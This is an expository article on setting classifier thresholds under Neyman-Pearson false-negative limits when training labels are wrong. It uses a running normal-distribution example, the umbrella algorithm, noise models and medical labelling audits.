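# Keeping a false-negative limit when the training labels are wrong

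## Error limits and label noise: the background

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, usually learned from examples that people or instruments have labelled. Its mistakes are rarely equally serious. A cancer screen that misses a tumour may lead to a death, which is far worse than the worry and further test that follow when it flags a healthy person. One response is to give each type of mistake a numerical weight and minimize the weighted total. Clinicians often set a limit on the worse mistake instead, then minimize the other within that limit. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) attributes this practice to the difficulty of quantifying harms such as anxiety and pain.

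Label noise means that some examples have wrong labels. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that around 5% of labels in real-world databases are incorrect, which is as large as the error limits researchers in this field typically set. A false-negative limit applies to people who truly have the disease, but the data show only who was recorded as having it.

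### A score, a threshold and two error rates

Most classifiers work in two steps. A scoring function, such as a logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network, turns each case into a number, and a threshold turns the number into a decision. Take "positive" to mean a case that truly has the condition, and suppose that positives tend to score high, so that the classifier flags every case at or above the threshold. Two rates describe its mistakes:

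- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of true positives that the classifier calls negative.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of true negatives that it calls positive.

The false-negative limit, written α, is the highest FNR allowed. Lowering the threshold reduces the FNR and raises the FPR. (Papers on the subject often code the positives as class 0 and call the FNR the "type I error", which takes some getting used to.)

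One example will serve throughout. Positives have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, written N(2,1), and negatives have scores that follow N(0,1). It is the mirror image of a simulation by Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1), a threshold t gives

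FNR = Φ(t − 2) and FPR = 1 − Φ(t).

For a limit of 5%, t − 2 must be −1.645, so t = 0.355 and the FPR is about 36%. A higher threshold breaks the limit, and a lower one only adds false alarms.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Ordinary training tries to minimize the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong. If π is the share of positives in the population, this average error is π·FNR + (1 − π)·FPR, so each error rate is weighted by how common its class is, regardless of how much that kind of mistake matters.

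In the running example with equally many positives and negatives, the average error is lowest at a threshold of 1, where the classifier misses 16% of positives, about three times the 5% limit. If only 1% of people have the condition, the threshold with the lowest average error rises to about 3.3. The classifier then misses 90% of positives, but its average error is just under 1%. In the same population, the classifier that meets the 5% limit has an average error of 36%, so it looks far worse when judged by average error. *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) gives the example of a tumour detector that misses half of all malignant tumours but has an average error of about 1%, because only one tumour in a thousand is malignant.

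Giving missed cases more weight than false alarms can fix this in principle. In the 1% population, a missed case would need about 360 times the weight of a false alarm for the threshold with the lowest weighted error to be 0.355. But calculating that ratio requires knowing both score distributions, and few people would have proposed it in advance, so the false-negative limit is easier to state.

### The Neyman-Pearson problem

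Neyman-Pearson classification takes the limit as given and solves:

minimize FPR, subject to FNR ≤ α.

The name comes from hypothesis testing, where a statistician fixes the rate of one error and looks for the most powerful test. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test when both distributions are known flags a case if the ratio of its density among positives to its density among negatives is high enough. In the running example this ratio is exp(2x − 2) for a score x, which rises with x. A threshold on the score is therefore optimal, and no other rule based on the score could bring the FPR below 36% without breaking the false-negative limit.

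With several classes, the designer may want to limit the error rate of more than one. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, minimize a weighted sum of the error rates of all classes, subject to a separate limit α_k for each class k on a chosen list. Sometimes no classifier meets all these limits. A single limit on the FNR in the two-class problem can always be met, because flagging everybody gives an FNR of zero. But if we add a 20% limit on the FPR to the running example, no classifier satisfies both limits. Tian and Feng attach a penalty to each limit and adjust the penalties, which turns the problem into a cost-weighted one. If the resulting lower bound on the objective exceeds the largest value the objective could take, the limits are incompatible.

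Ordered classes allow a less demanding formulation. In *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) sort patients into severe, moderate and healthy, and limit only the mistakes that place a patient in a milder class than the true one. These limits can always be met, because a classifier that labels every patient severe never understates severity.

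### What it can mean to keep the limit

In practice nobody knows the score distributions. The true FNR of a classifier built from a sample depends on which cases were sampled, so a claim that the method "controls the FNR at 5%" may refer to any of three guarantees.

A limit that holds **on average** means that the mean of the true FNRs is at most α over many repetitions, each with fresh data and a fresh classifier. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for achieving this. For a screen with n positives that played no part in training, the method reduces to choosing the highest threshold at which (missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With a 5% limit, 19 positives are enough, because a threshold at the lowest of their scores misses none of them and gives a ratio of 1/20. If scores are continuous, the mean FNR is then exactly 5%, but the true FNR exceeds 5% in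 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, of the repetitions.

Their own test with medical images has the same feature. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that the model missed, with a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean loss was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of that spread comes from measuring the loss on only 781 images. The method also requires an error that never rises as the classifier becomes more cautious, and the FNR meets this condition. For errors that do not, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on having enough calibration data for the number of candidate thresholds.

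Under an asymptotic guarantee, the error rate approaches α or a lower value as the sample grows. Tian and Feng prove results of this kind and describe the control as approximate. With a finite sample, the error rate can be systematically above α. Huang studied a classifier that combines several biomarkers and sets its threshold so that exactly 95% of the training positives pass. It caught fewer than 95% of new positives on average, because the fitting procedure had picked the combination that looked best on the training data, partly by luck. Huang corrects the threshold for this bias, but also observes that no classifier that converges to the ideal one can be certain to satisfy the limit on finite data. The ideal classifier's error rate is generally exactly α, so the error rates of classifiers that estimate it tend to fall on both sides of α.

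**With high probability.** The promise is that

P(true FNR > α) ≤ δ

for the classifier actually built, where δ is a small tolerance such as 5%. The probability on the left is the violation rate: the share of repeated training runs whose true FNR exceeds the limit. A hospital deploys a single classifier, and can take little comfort from an average over classifiers it never built, so this is usually the promise it needs.

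Setting the threshold so that the error rate in the data just meets the limit does not reliably keep the true error rate within it. In the simulation behind the running example, Tong and colleagues did this for 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with a limit of 5%. About half of the resulting classifiers had true error rates above 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better. Both methods set the estimated error rate at 5% and leave no margin for sampling error, so the true rate exceeds the limit about half the time.

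### The order-statistic threshold

The remedy of Tong and colleagues is to aim below the limit by a margin that they can calculate exactly. Their "NP umbrella algorithm" works with any method that produces scores. With positives scoring high, it runs as follows:

1. Set aside n positives at random, and train the scoring function on the remaining positives and the negatives.
2. Score the held-out positives and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
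3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, with k as large as the tolerance δ permits.

To find k, let c be the score below which a share α of all true positives fall. In the running example c is 0.355. The classifier breaks the limit exactly when its threshold lies above c. The k-th lowest held-out score lies above c only if fewer than k of the n held-out positives scored below c. Each of them does so with probability α, independently of the others, so their number follows a binomial distribution, and

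violation rate = Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) of C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The algorithm takes the largest k that keeps this sum at or under δ. Wang and colleagues state the formula in this orientation, and the supplement to the journal version of the umbrella paper, *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (2018), contains the short proof. If scores can tie, the sum is an upper bound. Nothing in the argument depends on the shape of the distributions or on the quality of the scoring function. A poor scoring function costs false alarms and leaves the guarantee intact.

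The most cautious choice is k = 1, the lowest held-out score. It fails only if all n held-out positives score above c, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The guarantee therefore requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α). For α = δ = 0.05, 58 positives give a failure probability of 0.0510 and 59 give 0.0485, so the minimum is 59. Raising only δ to 0.1 lowers the minimum to 45, and raising only α to 0.1 lowers it to 29. (Tong and colleagues swap these two figures.) A 1% limit (α = 0.01) with δ = 0.05 requires 299 positives.

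Holding out only the minimum of 59 positives leads to many false alarms. The true FNR then averages only 1.7%, and a classifier at that FNR in the running example has an FPR of 55%. With 500 positives, the algorithm can set the threshold at the 17th lowest score, which gives an average FNR of 3.4% and a corresponding FPR of 43%. With 1,000, it can use the 39th lowest, and the FPR falls to about 41%, compared with 36% under perfect knowledge. Extra negatives may improve the scoring function, but they don't help set the threshold.

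Results on real data support holding positives out. Tong and colleagues applied three ways of setting a threshold to gene-expression data from 498 neuroblastoma samples, 176 of them high-risk, with α = δ = 0.1. They split the data 1,000 times and counted how often the false-negative rate on the test part exceeded 10%. When they set a random forest's threshold on the training data, the rate exceeded 10% in every split. The forest missed 53% of high-risk samples on average, presumably because it had nearly memorized the training cases and scored them too well. With the umbrella algorithm it missed 5%, but its FPR rose from 0.3% to 13%. The false-negative rate still exceeded 10% in 11% of the splits, slightly more than δ. This is weak evidence against the guarantee, since the test parts held only 124 samples and their error rates are noisy.

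Holding out positives to set the threshold hurts the classifier when positives are scarce. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, consider 50 positives with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Setting the threshold requires 45 of them, which leaves five for training. Their alternative uses every case for both training and setting the threshold, and in a simulation of this situation it cut the FPR from 61% to 45%. It assumes that the features of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, whereas the umbrella algorithm assumes only that cases are drawn independently from the same population.

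It also assumes that the held-out positives are positive.

### Describing wrong labels

The recorded label is the label in the data, which may differ from the true label. The most important feature of labeling errors is what their probability depends on.

Under class-conditional noise, the chance that a label is wrong depends only on the true class. Every true positive has the same probability ρ₊ of being recorded as negative, and every true negative has the same probability ρ₋ of being recorded as positive. A clerk who mistypes codes at random produces this kind of noise. Under case-dependent noise, the probability also varies with the case itself, as when radiologists overlook faint tumours more often than conspicuous ones. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, treat class-conditional noise as the special case in which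 the two probabilities are constant. They consider it reasonable to expect more noise on harder cases when humans do the labelling, as is usual in medicine.

The transition matrix T lists the probability that a case of each true class receives each recorded label. For two classes, its rows are (1 − ρ₊, ρ₊) for truly positive cases and (ρ₋, 1 − ρ₋) for truly negative cases. A second description uses the share of truly positive cases among recorded positives, p, and among recorded negatives, q. With perfect labels, p = 1 and q = 0.

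Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people have a disease, that ρ₊ is 10% and that ρ₋ is 2%. The expected counts are:

| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True negative | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Reading along the rows gives T. Reading down the columns gives p = 900/1,080, or 83%, and q = 100/8,920, or 1.1%. Bayes' rule does the same thing in symbols. Let π be the share of true positives and r the share of recorded positives, so that r = π(1 − ρ₊) + (1 − π)ρ₋. Then

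p = π(1 − ρ₊)/r and q = πρ₊/(1 − r).

In the other direction, π = pr + q(1 − r), and then

ρ₊ = q(1 − r)/π and ρ₋ = (1 − p)r/(1 − π).

The share r is visible in the data, provided that the data are a random sample of the population. If researchers instead collected fixed numbers of recorded positives and recorded negatives, r reflects their design, and the conversion needs a figure from outside. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the two-class conversion. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, give it for any number of classes. (A further formula in the latter paper, which rebuilds the true class distributions by averaging the recorded ones with weights from T, does not hold in general. Averaging groups that are already mixed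 mixes them further, and undoing the mixture takes a matrix inverse.)

When the disease becomes rarer, p falls even if T stays the same. If only 100 of the 10,000 people are ill, the records contain 90 true positives and 198 false ones, and p drops from 83% to 31%. A labelling process that errs on only 2% of healthy people can thus produce a set of "positives" that is mostly healthy, and a screening threshold would be based on this set.

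Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, treat the choice between the descriptions as depending on the application. They worked with nuclear particle detectors, where every source of neutrons also emits gamma rays, so the natural starting point is an impure sample and its share of impurities. They also require p > q, meaning that a recorded positive must be more likely than a recorded negative to be truly positive. This is equivalent to ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1, and without it the labels would be either uninformative or negatively correlated with the true classes.

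For setting thresholds, p and q are usually the more convenient pair. Under class-conditional noise, the scores of recorded positives in the running example follow a mixture, with a share p from N(2,1) and a share 1 − p from N(0,1). The healthy cases in the mixture lower a naive threshold, which causes more false alarms but keeps the false-negative rate within the limit. Under case-dependent noise, p and q are still defined as shares, but the true positives among the recorded positives are no longer typical of all true positives. If the faint tumours are missing from the recorded positives, the held-out scores look better than they should, and the false-negative rate can exceed the limit.

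## When wrong labels break the limit, and when they do not

The naive method treats the recorded labels as correct and applies the umbrella algorithm to the recorded positives. Its true FNR can be far below the limit or well above it, depending on which labels are wrong.

### Healthy people among the recorded positives

Start with class-conditional noise. The true positives among the recorded positives, a share p, are then a random sample of all true positives, so the classifier misses them at its true FNR. The remaining 1 − p are a random sample of healthy people, and the classifier calls a share of them negative equal to its specificity, which is 1 − FPR. The recorded FNR, meaning the FNR computed as if the recorded labels were true, is therefore

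recorded FNR = p·FNR + (1 − p)·specificity.

This is the mixture assumption of Yao and colleagues, applied to error rates. Subtracting the true FNR from both sides gives

recorded FNR − FNR = (1 − p)(specificity − FNR).

The right-hand side is positive when p < 1 and the classifier calls healthy people negative more often than ill people, as any classifier better than chance does. The recorded FNR is then higher than the true FNR, so a threshold that keeps the recorded FNR within the limit also keeps the true FNR within it. The other noise parameter, q, does not affect this result. Under class-conditional noise, ill people recorded as negative reduce the number of cases available for setting the threshold but do not bias it.

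In the running example with p = 0.85, the naive threshold solves 0.85·Φ(t − 2) + 0.15·Φ(t) = 0.05, which gives t ≈ −0.52, compared with 0.355 with correct labels. At −0.52 the classifier misses only 0.6% of true positives, but it flags 70% of healthy people instead of 36%. About nine tenths of its recorded "misses" are healthy people it correctly classified as negative. Yao and colleagues reverse the scores in this example, so that the protected class scores low and the threshold is 2.52. They drew 1,000 samples at each size, from 200 to 2,000 recorded cases, and the true error stayed far below 5%. Even with milder contamination (p = 0.95), the FPR rises to 48%, while the true FNR is 2.5%.

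A better scoring function is only a partial remedy. Since p·FNR cannot be negative, a recorded FNR of at most α requires (1 − p)·specificity ≤ α, and so

FPR ≥ 1 − α/(1 − p).

With α = 5% and p = 0.85, the classifier must flag at least 67% of healthy people, even if its score separates the classes perfectly. In the earlier example where 100 people in 10,000 were ill, p was 0.31, so the classifier must flag at least 93%. Results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this bound. They drew two classes uniformly from overlapping circles, set p = 0.9 and applied the naive method with a 5% limit. With 5,000 recorded cases per class, the true error on the protected class was 0.0% on average, and the error on the other class was 57%, above the bound of 50%. The best straight-line boundary fitted to correct labels would give an error of about 14% on the other class.

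The high-probability guarantee also holds. The umbrella algorithm keeps the recorded FNR under α with probability at least 1 − δ, and the true FNR is lower still. Yao and colleagues prove this after adding to δ the probability that training on wrong labels produces a reversed score, one that tends to rank recorded negatives above recorded positives. The difference between the average features of the two recorded groups is p − q times the true difference, so a reversed score is unlikely unless p is close to q or the sample is small.

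Their simulations show how wide the margin becomes. With normally distributed features, α = δ = 5% and 2,000 recorded cases per class, none of 1,000 naive classifiers broke the limit. The average FPR was 49% with p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, and 65% with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Perfect knowledge of the distributions would give 28%. (Part of the difference is the umbrella algorithm's ordinary allowance for sampling error.)

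They found the same thing with real emails. They set a 10% limit on the share of genuine messages classified as spam, with δ = 10%, and corrupted the training labels so that p was 0.95 and q was 0.05. Over 1,000 repetitions with each of four learning methods, the naive violation rate was zero for three methods and 0.4% for the support vector machine. The naive filters let through 15% to 31% of spam, compared with 12% to 23% when the threshold allowed for the known noise.

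Under class-conditional noise, the naive method keeps the false-negative limit but is more conservative than necessary. Correcting the threshold can make it less conservative, but a correction that overestimates the noise can break the limit.

### Faint positives missing from the records

The identity assumes that the true positives in the records are typical of all true positives. Case-dependent noise breaks this assumption. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, a classifier will probably give it a low score too.

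Suppose that radiologists overlook half of the positives who score under 1 in the running example, and that they never record a healthy person as positive. About 16% of positives score under 1, so only 8% of positives have a wrong label, and p is exactly 1. The naive method looks for the threshold below which 5% of recorded positives fall. By Bayes' rule,

FNR = recorded FNR × (share of all positives with a positive record) / (share of positives below the threshold with a positive record).

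The true FNR is 5.0% × 0.921/0.5 = 9.2%, nearly double the limit. The threshold rises from 0.355 to 0.67, and the FPR falls from 36% to 25%. In the recorded figures, the system appears to meet its limit with fewer false alarms.

The umbrella algorithm's safety margin only partly offsets the wrong labels, and it helps less as the number of held-out positives grows. The formula for the algorithm's violation rate assumes that each held-out positive scores below 0.355 with probability 5%. Here the probability is only 2.7%, because half of the low scorers are missing. With the minimum of 59 held-out positives, the violation rate is about 20% instead of 5%. It is about 79% with 500 and 98% with 1,000. The rate rises because the margin is an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks with more data, while the bias from the missing positives remains.

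Labelling errors on healthy people can also depend on the case. If the healthy people recorded as positive are those who look ill, they score high and rarely count as recorded misses. They add to the number of recorded positives but add few misses, so the true FNR can reach α/p. The table compares these possibilities, with 5% of recorded positives scoring below the threshold in every row.

| Fault in the recorded positives | Threshold | True FNR | FPR |
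|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 15% are healthy people drawn at random | −0.52 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 15% are healthy people who all score above 1 | 0.44 | 5.9% | 33% |
| Half of the positives under 1 are missing | 0.67 | 9.2% | 25% |
| All of the positives under 1 are missing | 1.16 | 20.1% | 12% |

Missing positives do more damage here than healthy look-alikes, and there is a simple bound on it. Let ρ be the share of all true positives whose record is negative. At worst the classifier misses every one of them, along with a share α/p of the true positives who do have a positive record. Hence

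FNR ≤ ρ + (1 − ρ)·α/p.

With a 5% limit, p = 1 and wrong labels for 5% of positives, the true FNR could be as high as 9.75%, nearly double the limit. That happens only if the wrong labels fall on exactly the lowest-scoring positives.

A mixture of faults can bias the naive threshold in either direction. If faint positives are missing as above, and healthy people drawn at random make up 3.7% of the recorded positives, the two biases cancel and the threshold happens to be correct. With more healthy people in the group it is too cautious, and with fewer it breaks the limit. The direction of the error therefore depends on both p and which positives are missing.

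A common assumption in this literature does not protect the limit either. For case-dependent noise, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two error probabilities to sum to less than 1 for every case, so that each label remains informative. In the faint-positives example, the sum is 0.5 for cases that score under 1 and 0 for the rest. Every case meets the condition, but the true FNR is still 9.2%.

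### A probability cut-off carried over from elsewhere

Class-conditional noise can also break the limit when the threshold is not set using recorded positives. Many models output a probability, and a clinic may flag everyone whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed figure, perhaps from a guideline or an earlier study with better labels.

In the running example with 10% prevalence, a person whose score is at the correct threshold of 0.355 has a 2.97% probability of disease. Flagging everyone at or above 2.97% gives an FNR of 5.0% if the probabilities are right. Suppose the training records miss 30% of positives at random and record no negatives as positive. A model that fits these records perfectly will estimate the probability that a person is recorded as positive, which is only 70% of the probability of disease. The same 2.97% cut-off then excludes people whose true risk is as high as 4.2%.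 The score threshold rises from 0.355 to 0.54, the FNR rises to 7.2%, and the FPR falls to 29%.

With both kinds of error, the model estimates

P(recorded positive) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·P(truly positive),

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are, as before, the probabilities of a wrong record for true positives and true negatives. A cut-off c on the left-hand side corresponds to a cut-off of (c − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) on the true probability. This exceeds c, so that the classifier becomes less cautious, exactly when c/(1 − c) > ρ₋/ρ₊. For the cut-off in the example and ρ₊ = 30%, the turning point is ρ₋ = 0.9%. If 2% of healthy people have a positive record, the same cut-off gives an FNR of 2.2% and an FPR of 51%. Screening cut-offs are low, so it does not take many false positive records to push the error to the safe side. But where positive records require a biopsy, ρ₋ may be close to zero, and missed cases then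 dominate.

The clinic's error was to apply a threshold from one probability scale to probabilities on another. The wrong labels did not change the ranking of patients, because the recorded probability rises with the true one. If the clinic had instead set its threshold on held-out recorded positives, missing 30% of positives at random would have done no harm. The remaining positives would still be typical of all positives, so the threshold would again be 0.355, apart from sampling error.

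### Several classes with several limits

With more than two classes, the recorded error of a class is again a mixture. For class k, it is a sum over all true classes j. Each term is the share of class j among cases recorded as k, multiplied by the share of class j that the classifier does not assign to k. The naive method breaks a limit in some of Zhang and colleagues' results, although they mostly describe it as cautious in this setting.

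The experiments used one parameter, η, to control how often labels were wrong. With K classes, a case receives each wrong label with probability η/K, so the share of wrong labels is (K − 1)η/K. The experiments ran the multiclass solver of Tian and Feng on these labels without correction and measured errors against the true labels. This method is called "Vanilla", while "Naïve" refers to ordinary logistic regression with no error limits. The simulations were repeated 500 times for each setting, and the experiments on two real data sets, Landsat satellite images and measurements of dry beans, were repeated 100 times.

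The table shows the limits in brackets. The simulation figures are for 25,000 training cases, and the last column is derived from the reported objective values.

| Data | Wrong labels | True error of the limited classes | Mean error of the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (a), 3 classes | 6.7% | 7.7% (10%), 10.0% (15%) | 98% |
| Simulation (b), 4 classes | 7.5% | 0.1% (10%), 3.2% (5%) | nearly 100% |
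| Simulation (c), 3 classes | 6.7% | 7.1% (10%), **16.0%** (12%) | over 99% |
| Landsat, 6 classes | 4.2% | 6.7% (20%), 6.9% (10%) | 99% |
| Landsat | 8.3% | 3.3% (20%), **11.3%** (10%) | about 100% |
| Landsat | 12.5% | 3.8% (20%), **13.0%** (10%) | about 100% |
| Landsat | 16.7% | 5.3% (20%), **13.4%** (10%) | about 100% |
| Dry beans, 7 classes | 8.6% | 0.4% (5%), 0.0% (1%), 0.8% (3%) | 98% |

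In simulation (c), the classes are normal distributions with different spreads, and η is 0.10. One class exceeds its 12% limit by 4 percentage points on average. The excess is the same with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 25,000 training cases, so it is not a small-sample effect. On the Landsat data, the excess over the 10% limit grows from 1.3 to 3.4 points as η goes from 0.10 to 0.20. (The last column for Landsat assumes that the reported objective is the average of the six error rates. The paper calls it a sum, but a sum could not be as small as the printed values.)

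The right column shows that in every row the naive classifier rarely assigns anything to the classes that have no limit. In the Landsat runs with more noise, it assigns nearly every pixel to one of the two land types that have limits. In simulation (c), the three error rates added up to 1.23 with the naive method, compared with 0.79 when the same solver received clean labels.

Noise likely made the limits incompatible, which would explain why the method breaks a limit that it sets out to enforce. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the outcome of the solver's compatibility check.

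In simulation (c), 7.7% of the cases recorded in each limited class belong to another class. A perfect classifier would therefore have a recorded error of 7.7% in both, 2.3 points below one limit and 4.3 below the other. A classifier can reduce its recorded error by assigning cases from the third class to the limited classes, but it can assign each case to only one of them. Adding up the mixture terms shows that both recorded limits can hold only if the true errors of the two limited classes total at most 12.4 points, whereas the limits on true error allow 22. The total was about 21 for the solver with clean labels and still 23 for the naive classifier, which assigned almost no cases to the third class.

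The naive classifier certainly broke the recorded limit in simulation (c), as well as the true one. True members make up 92.3% of the cases recorded in the class in question, and the classifier gets 16.0% of them wrong. These mistakes alone bring the recorded error to 14.8%, above the limit of 12%. If the limits are incompatible, the solver's penalties grow without bound, and classes without a penalty lose nearly all their cases. The last column of the table matches this pattern.

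There is a competing explanation. Tian and Feng offer two versions of their solver, and Zhang and colleagues used the one that calculates error rates from the model's own probabilities. The other version counts errors on separate data. Even where logistic regression describes the true labels correctly, it generally does not describe the noisy ones, because noise keeps every recorded probability at or above η/K. The solver may have believed that it was meeting limits which it was in fact breaking. The published figures do not separate this from incompatibility, and both may have contributed. (Recomputing the answer from the simulated distributions does not work either. The class means printed in the paper seem to be wrong: in simulation (a) they would force an error of at least 24% on the second limited class, yet the solver with clean labels achieved 15%.)

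The Landsat results fit the incompatibility account fairly well. The class that breaks its limit makes up about 11% of pixels. When 4.2% of labels are wrong, about 7% of the cases recorded in this class belong elsewhere, and the true limit holds. When 8.3% are wrong, about 13% belong elsewhere, so even a perfect classifier would exceed the recorded 10% limit, and the true limit breaks too.

But incompatible or nearly incompatible limits do not always lead to this result, as the dry beans data show. Bombay, the rarest variety, has a 1% limit, and far more than 1% of the beans recorded as Bombay are something else. The true error still stayed under 1%, probably because Bombay beans are easy to recognize. Ordinary logistic regression missed only 1% to 2% of them. With several limits, the identity for two classes no longer guarantees the direction of the error. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues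 describe the naive method as "either too conservative or too aggressive", which is a better summary than "conservative" alone.

### Why a test set may not reveal the failure

The usual safeguard is to test the classifier on data not used to build it. This catches overfitting and unlucky sampling, but not labelling errors if the same radiologists labelled the test set in the same way. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, reserves "risk" for error measured against honest labels and uses "disagreement rate" when the labels may be faulty. A larger test set estimates the disagreement rate more precisely, but that rate may differ from the risk.

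For some purposes the disagreement rate is good enough. If every label is wrong with the same probability e, below one half, then

disagreement rate = e + (1 − 2e)·(true average error).

The classifier with the lowest disagreement rate therefore also has the lowest true error. Diochnos uses this preserved ordering to explain why ordinary training can succeed despite random noise. Enforcing an error limit also requires knowing whether the FNR is above or below 5%, which can't be determined from the ordering alone.

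The failures in this section differ in how easy they are to detect. Computing the recorded FNR reveals the misplaced probability cut-off. When 30% of positives are missing at random and there are no false positive labels, the recorded FNR is 7.2%, the same as the true FNR. A calibration check would miss the problem because the model's probabilities match the recorded labels perfectly. Also in simulation (c), a test on noisy labels would have revealed the failure, with a recorded error of at least 14.8%, above the 12% limit, and an almost total failure on the third class.

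Mislabelled faint positives produce no such warning. A new test set from the same clinic shows a recorded FNR of 5.0%, as does cross-validation, because the positives that the classifier misses most often are again missing from the records. Comparing classifiers makes the problem worse. The correct threshold of 0.355 has a recorded FNR of 2.7% and an FPR of 36%, while a threshold of 0.67 has a recorded FNR of 5.0% and an FPR of 25%. A hospital that wants the fewest false alarms within the limit will choose 0.67, which misses 9.2% of actual positives.

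No analysis of the same data can fix this without further assumptions. Suppose a second clinic labels every patient correctly, but the disease produces fewer faint cases there, so its true positives have the same scores as the first clinic's recorded positives. Suppose its negatives also match the first clinic's recorded negatives. The two clinics' data would then have identical distributions, however many patients they recorded, but the same classifier would have a true FNR of 5.0% in one and 9.2% in the other. The true FNR is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data does not determine it.

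## Finding out how the labels went wrong

Nobody can tell from the records whether a naive threshold is too cautious or breaks the limit, so someone has to relabel part of the data using a better source. This has to happen before training because which methods are safe depends on the kind of error. An overall error rate is not enough. The 5% estimate mentioned earlier, which Zhang and colleagues trace to 2021 work by Northcutt and colleagues, does not separate positives mislabeled as negative from negatives mislabeled as positive.

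### Disease that surfaces later

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next scheduled one. If a dataset takes its labels from the screening result alone, every interval cancer that was already present at the screen is wrongly labelled negative. False positive labels are rare in datasets that require a biopsy to record a positive.

In *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, Nanaa, Manavaki and colleagues (2025) reviewed the screening mammograms of 476 British women with interval cancers. Radiologists who also had the later diagnostic images could see something at the cancer site in 281 cases (59%). Only 24 of these showed obvious signs of malignancy, 118 showed subtle signs and 139 looked benign. The other 195 cancers, which were not visible, had an estimated median size of 1.7 mm at screening, based on a growth model.

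A 1.7 mm tumour counts as a positive if the classifier's task is to predict cancer over the next three years, but arguably not if the task is to find what a mammogram can show. Estimates of the share of interval cancers that readers "missed" vary accordingly. The share is 5% if only the obvious cases of Nanaa and colleagues count. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports 12.9% in another British cohort. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found 31% of 119 Swiss cases in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Their design was more careful because the radiologists did not know where the cancer had appeared and the set included 90 normal mammograms. Even so, doctors had already investigated 15 of the 37 "potentially missed" cancers after the original screen and found nothing.

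Faint cases are clearly more likely to be mislabelled. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, 93% of the cancers found at screening had AI scores in the top tenth, compared with 38% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of the interval cancers had probably not yet formed at the time of screening. But a dataset without them lacks mainly low-scoring positives, which causes the false-negative limit to fail.

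### Reports and diagnosis codes

Most large chest X-ray datasets get their labels from software that searches radiology reports. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) checked these labels for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in the public MIMIC-CXR collection. The software had marked only 14 of 1,080 radiologist-confirmed cases as positive. Of the 1,066 cases it missed, 55 had reports that denied the condition. The reports for the other 1,011 did not mention an abnormal heart size, so better text-searching software would not recover those cases. The reports probably omitted it because doctors treating acute illness leave out stable findings.

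In this audit, the software marked 16 cases positive and was right about 14 of them, so p is 88%. But the researchers had matched the 1,080 positives with 1,080 negatives, and the positives seem to be all those among 14,200 relabelled examinations. If the software's error rate on healthy hearts (2 in 1,080) held throughout, the full set would contain about 24 false positives alongside the 14 true ones, and p would be only 37%. That figure is rough because it is based on just two errors.

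Reports can also add positives that radiologists don't find on the X-ray. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists labeled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and labeled the reports without seeing the X-rays. Across 12 findings, the reports were negative for 469 of the 794 positives on the images (59%), and the images were negative for 245 of the 618 positives in the reports (40%). Which kind of disagreement was more common depended on the finding. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), the reports lacked 75% of the image positives, whereas for consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or cells), 63% of the report positives were not positive on the image.

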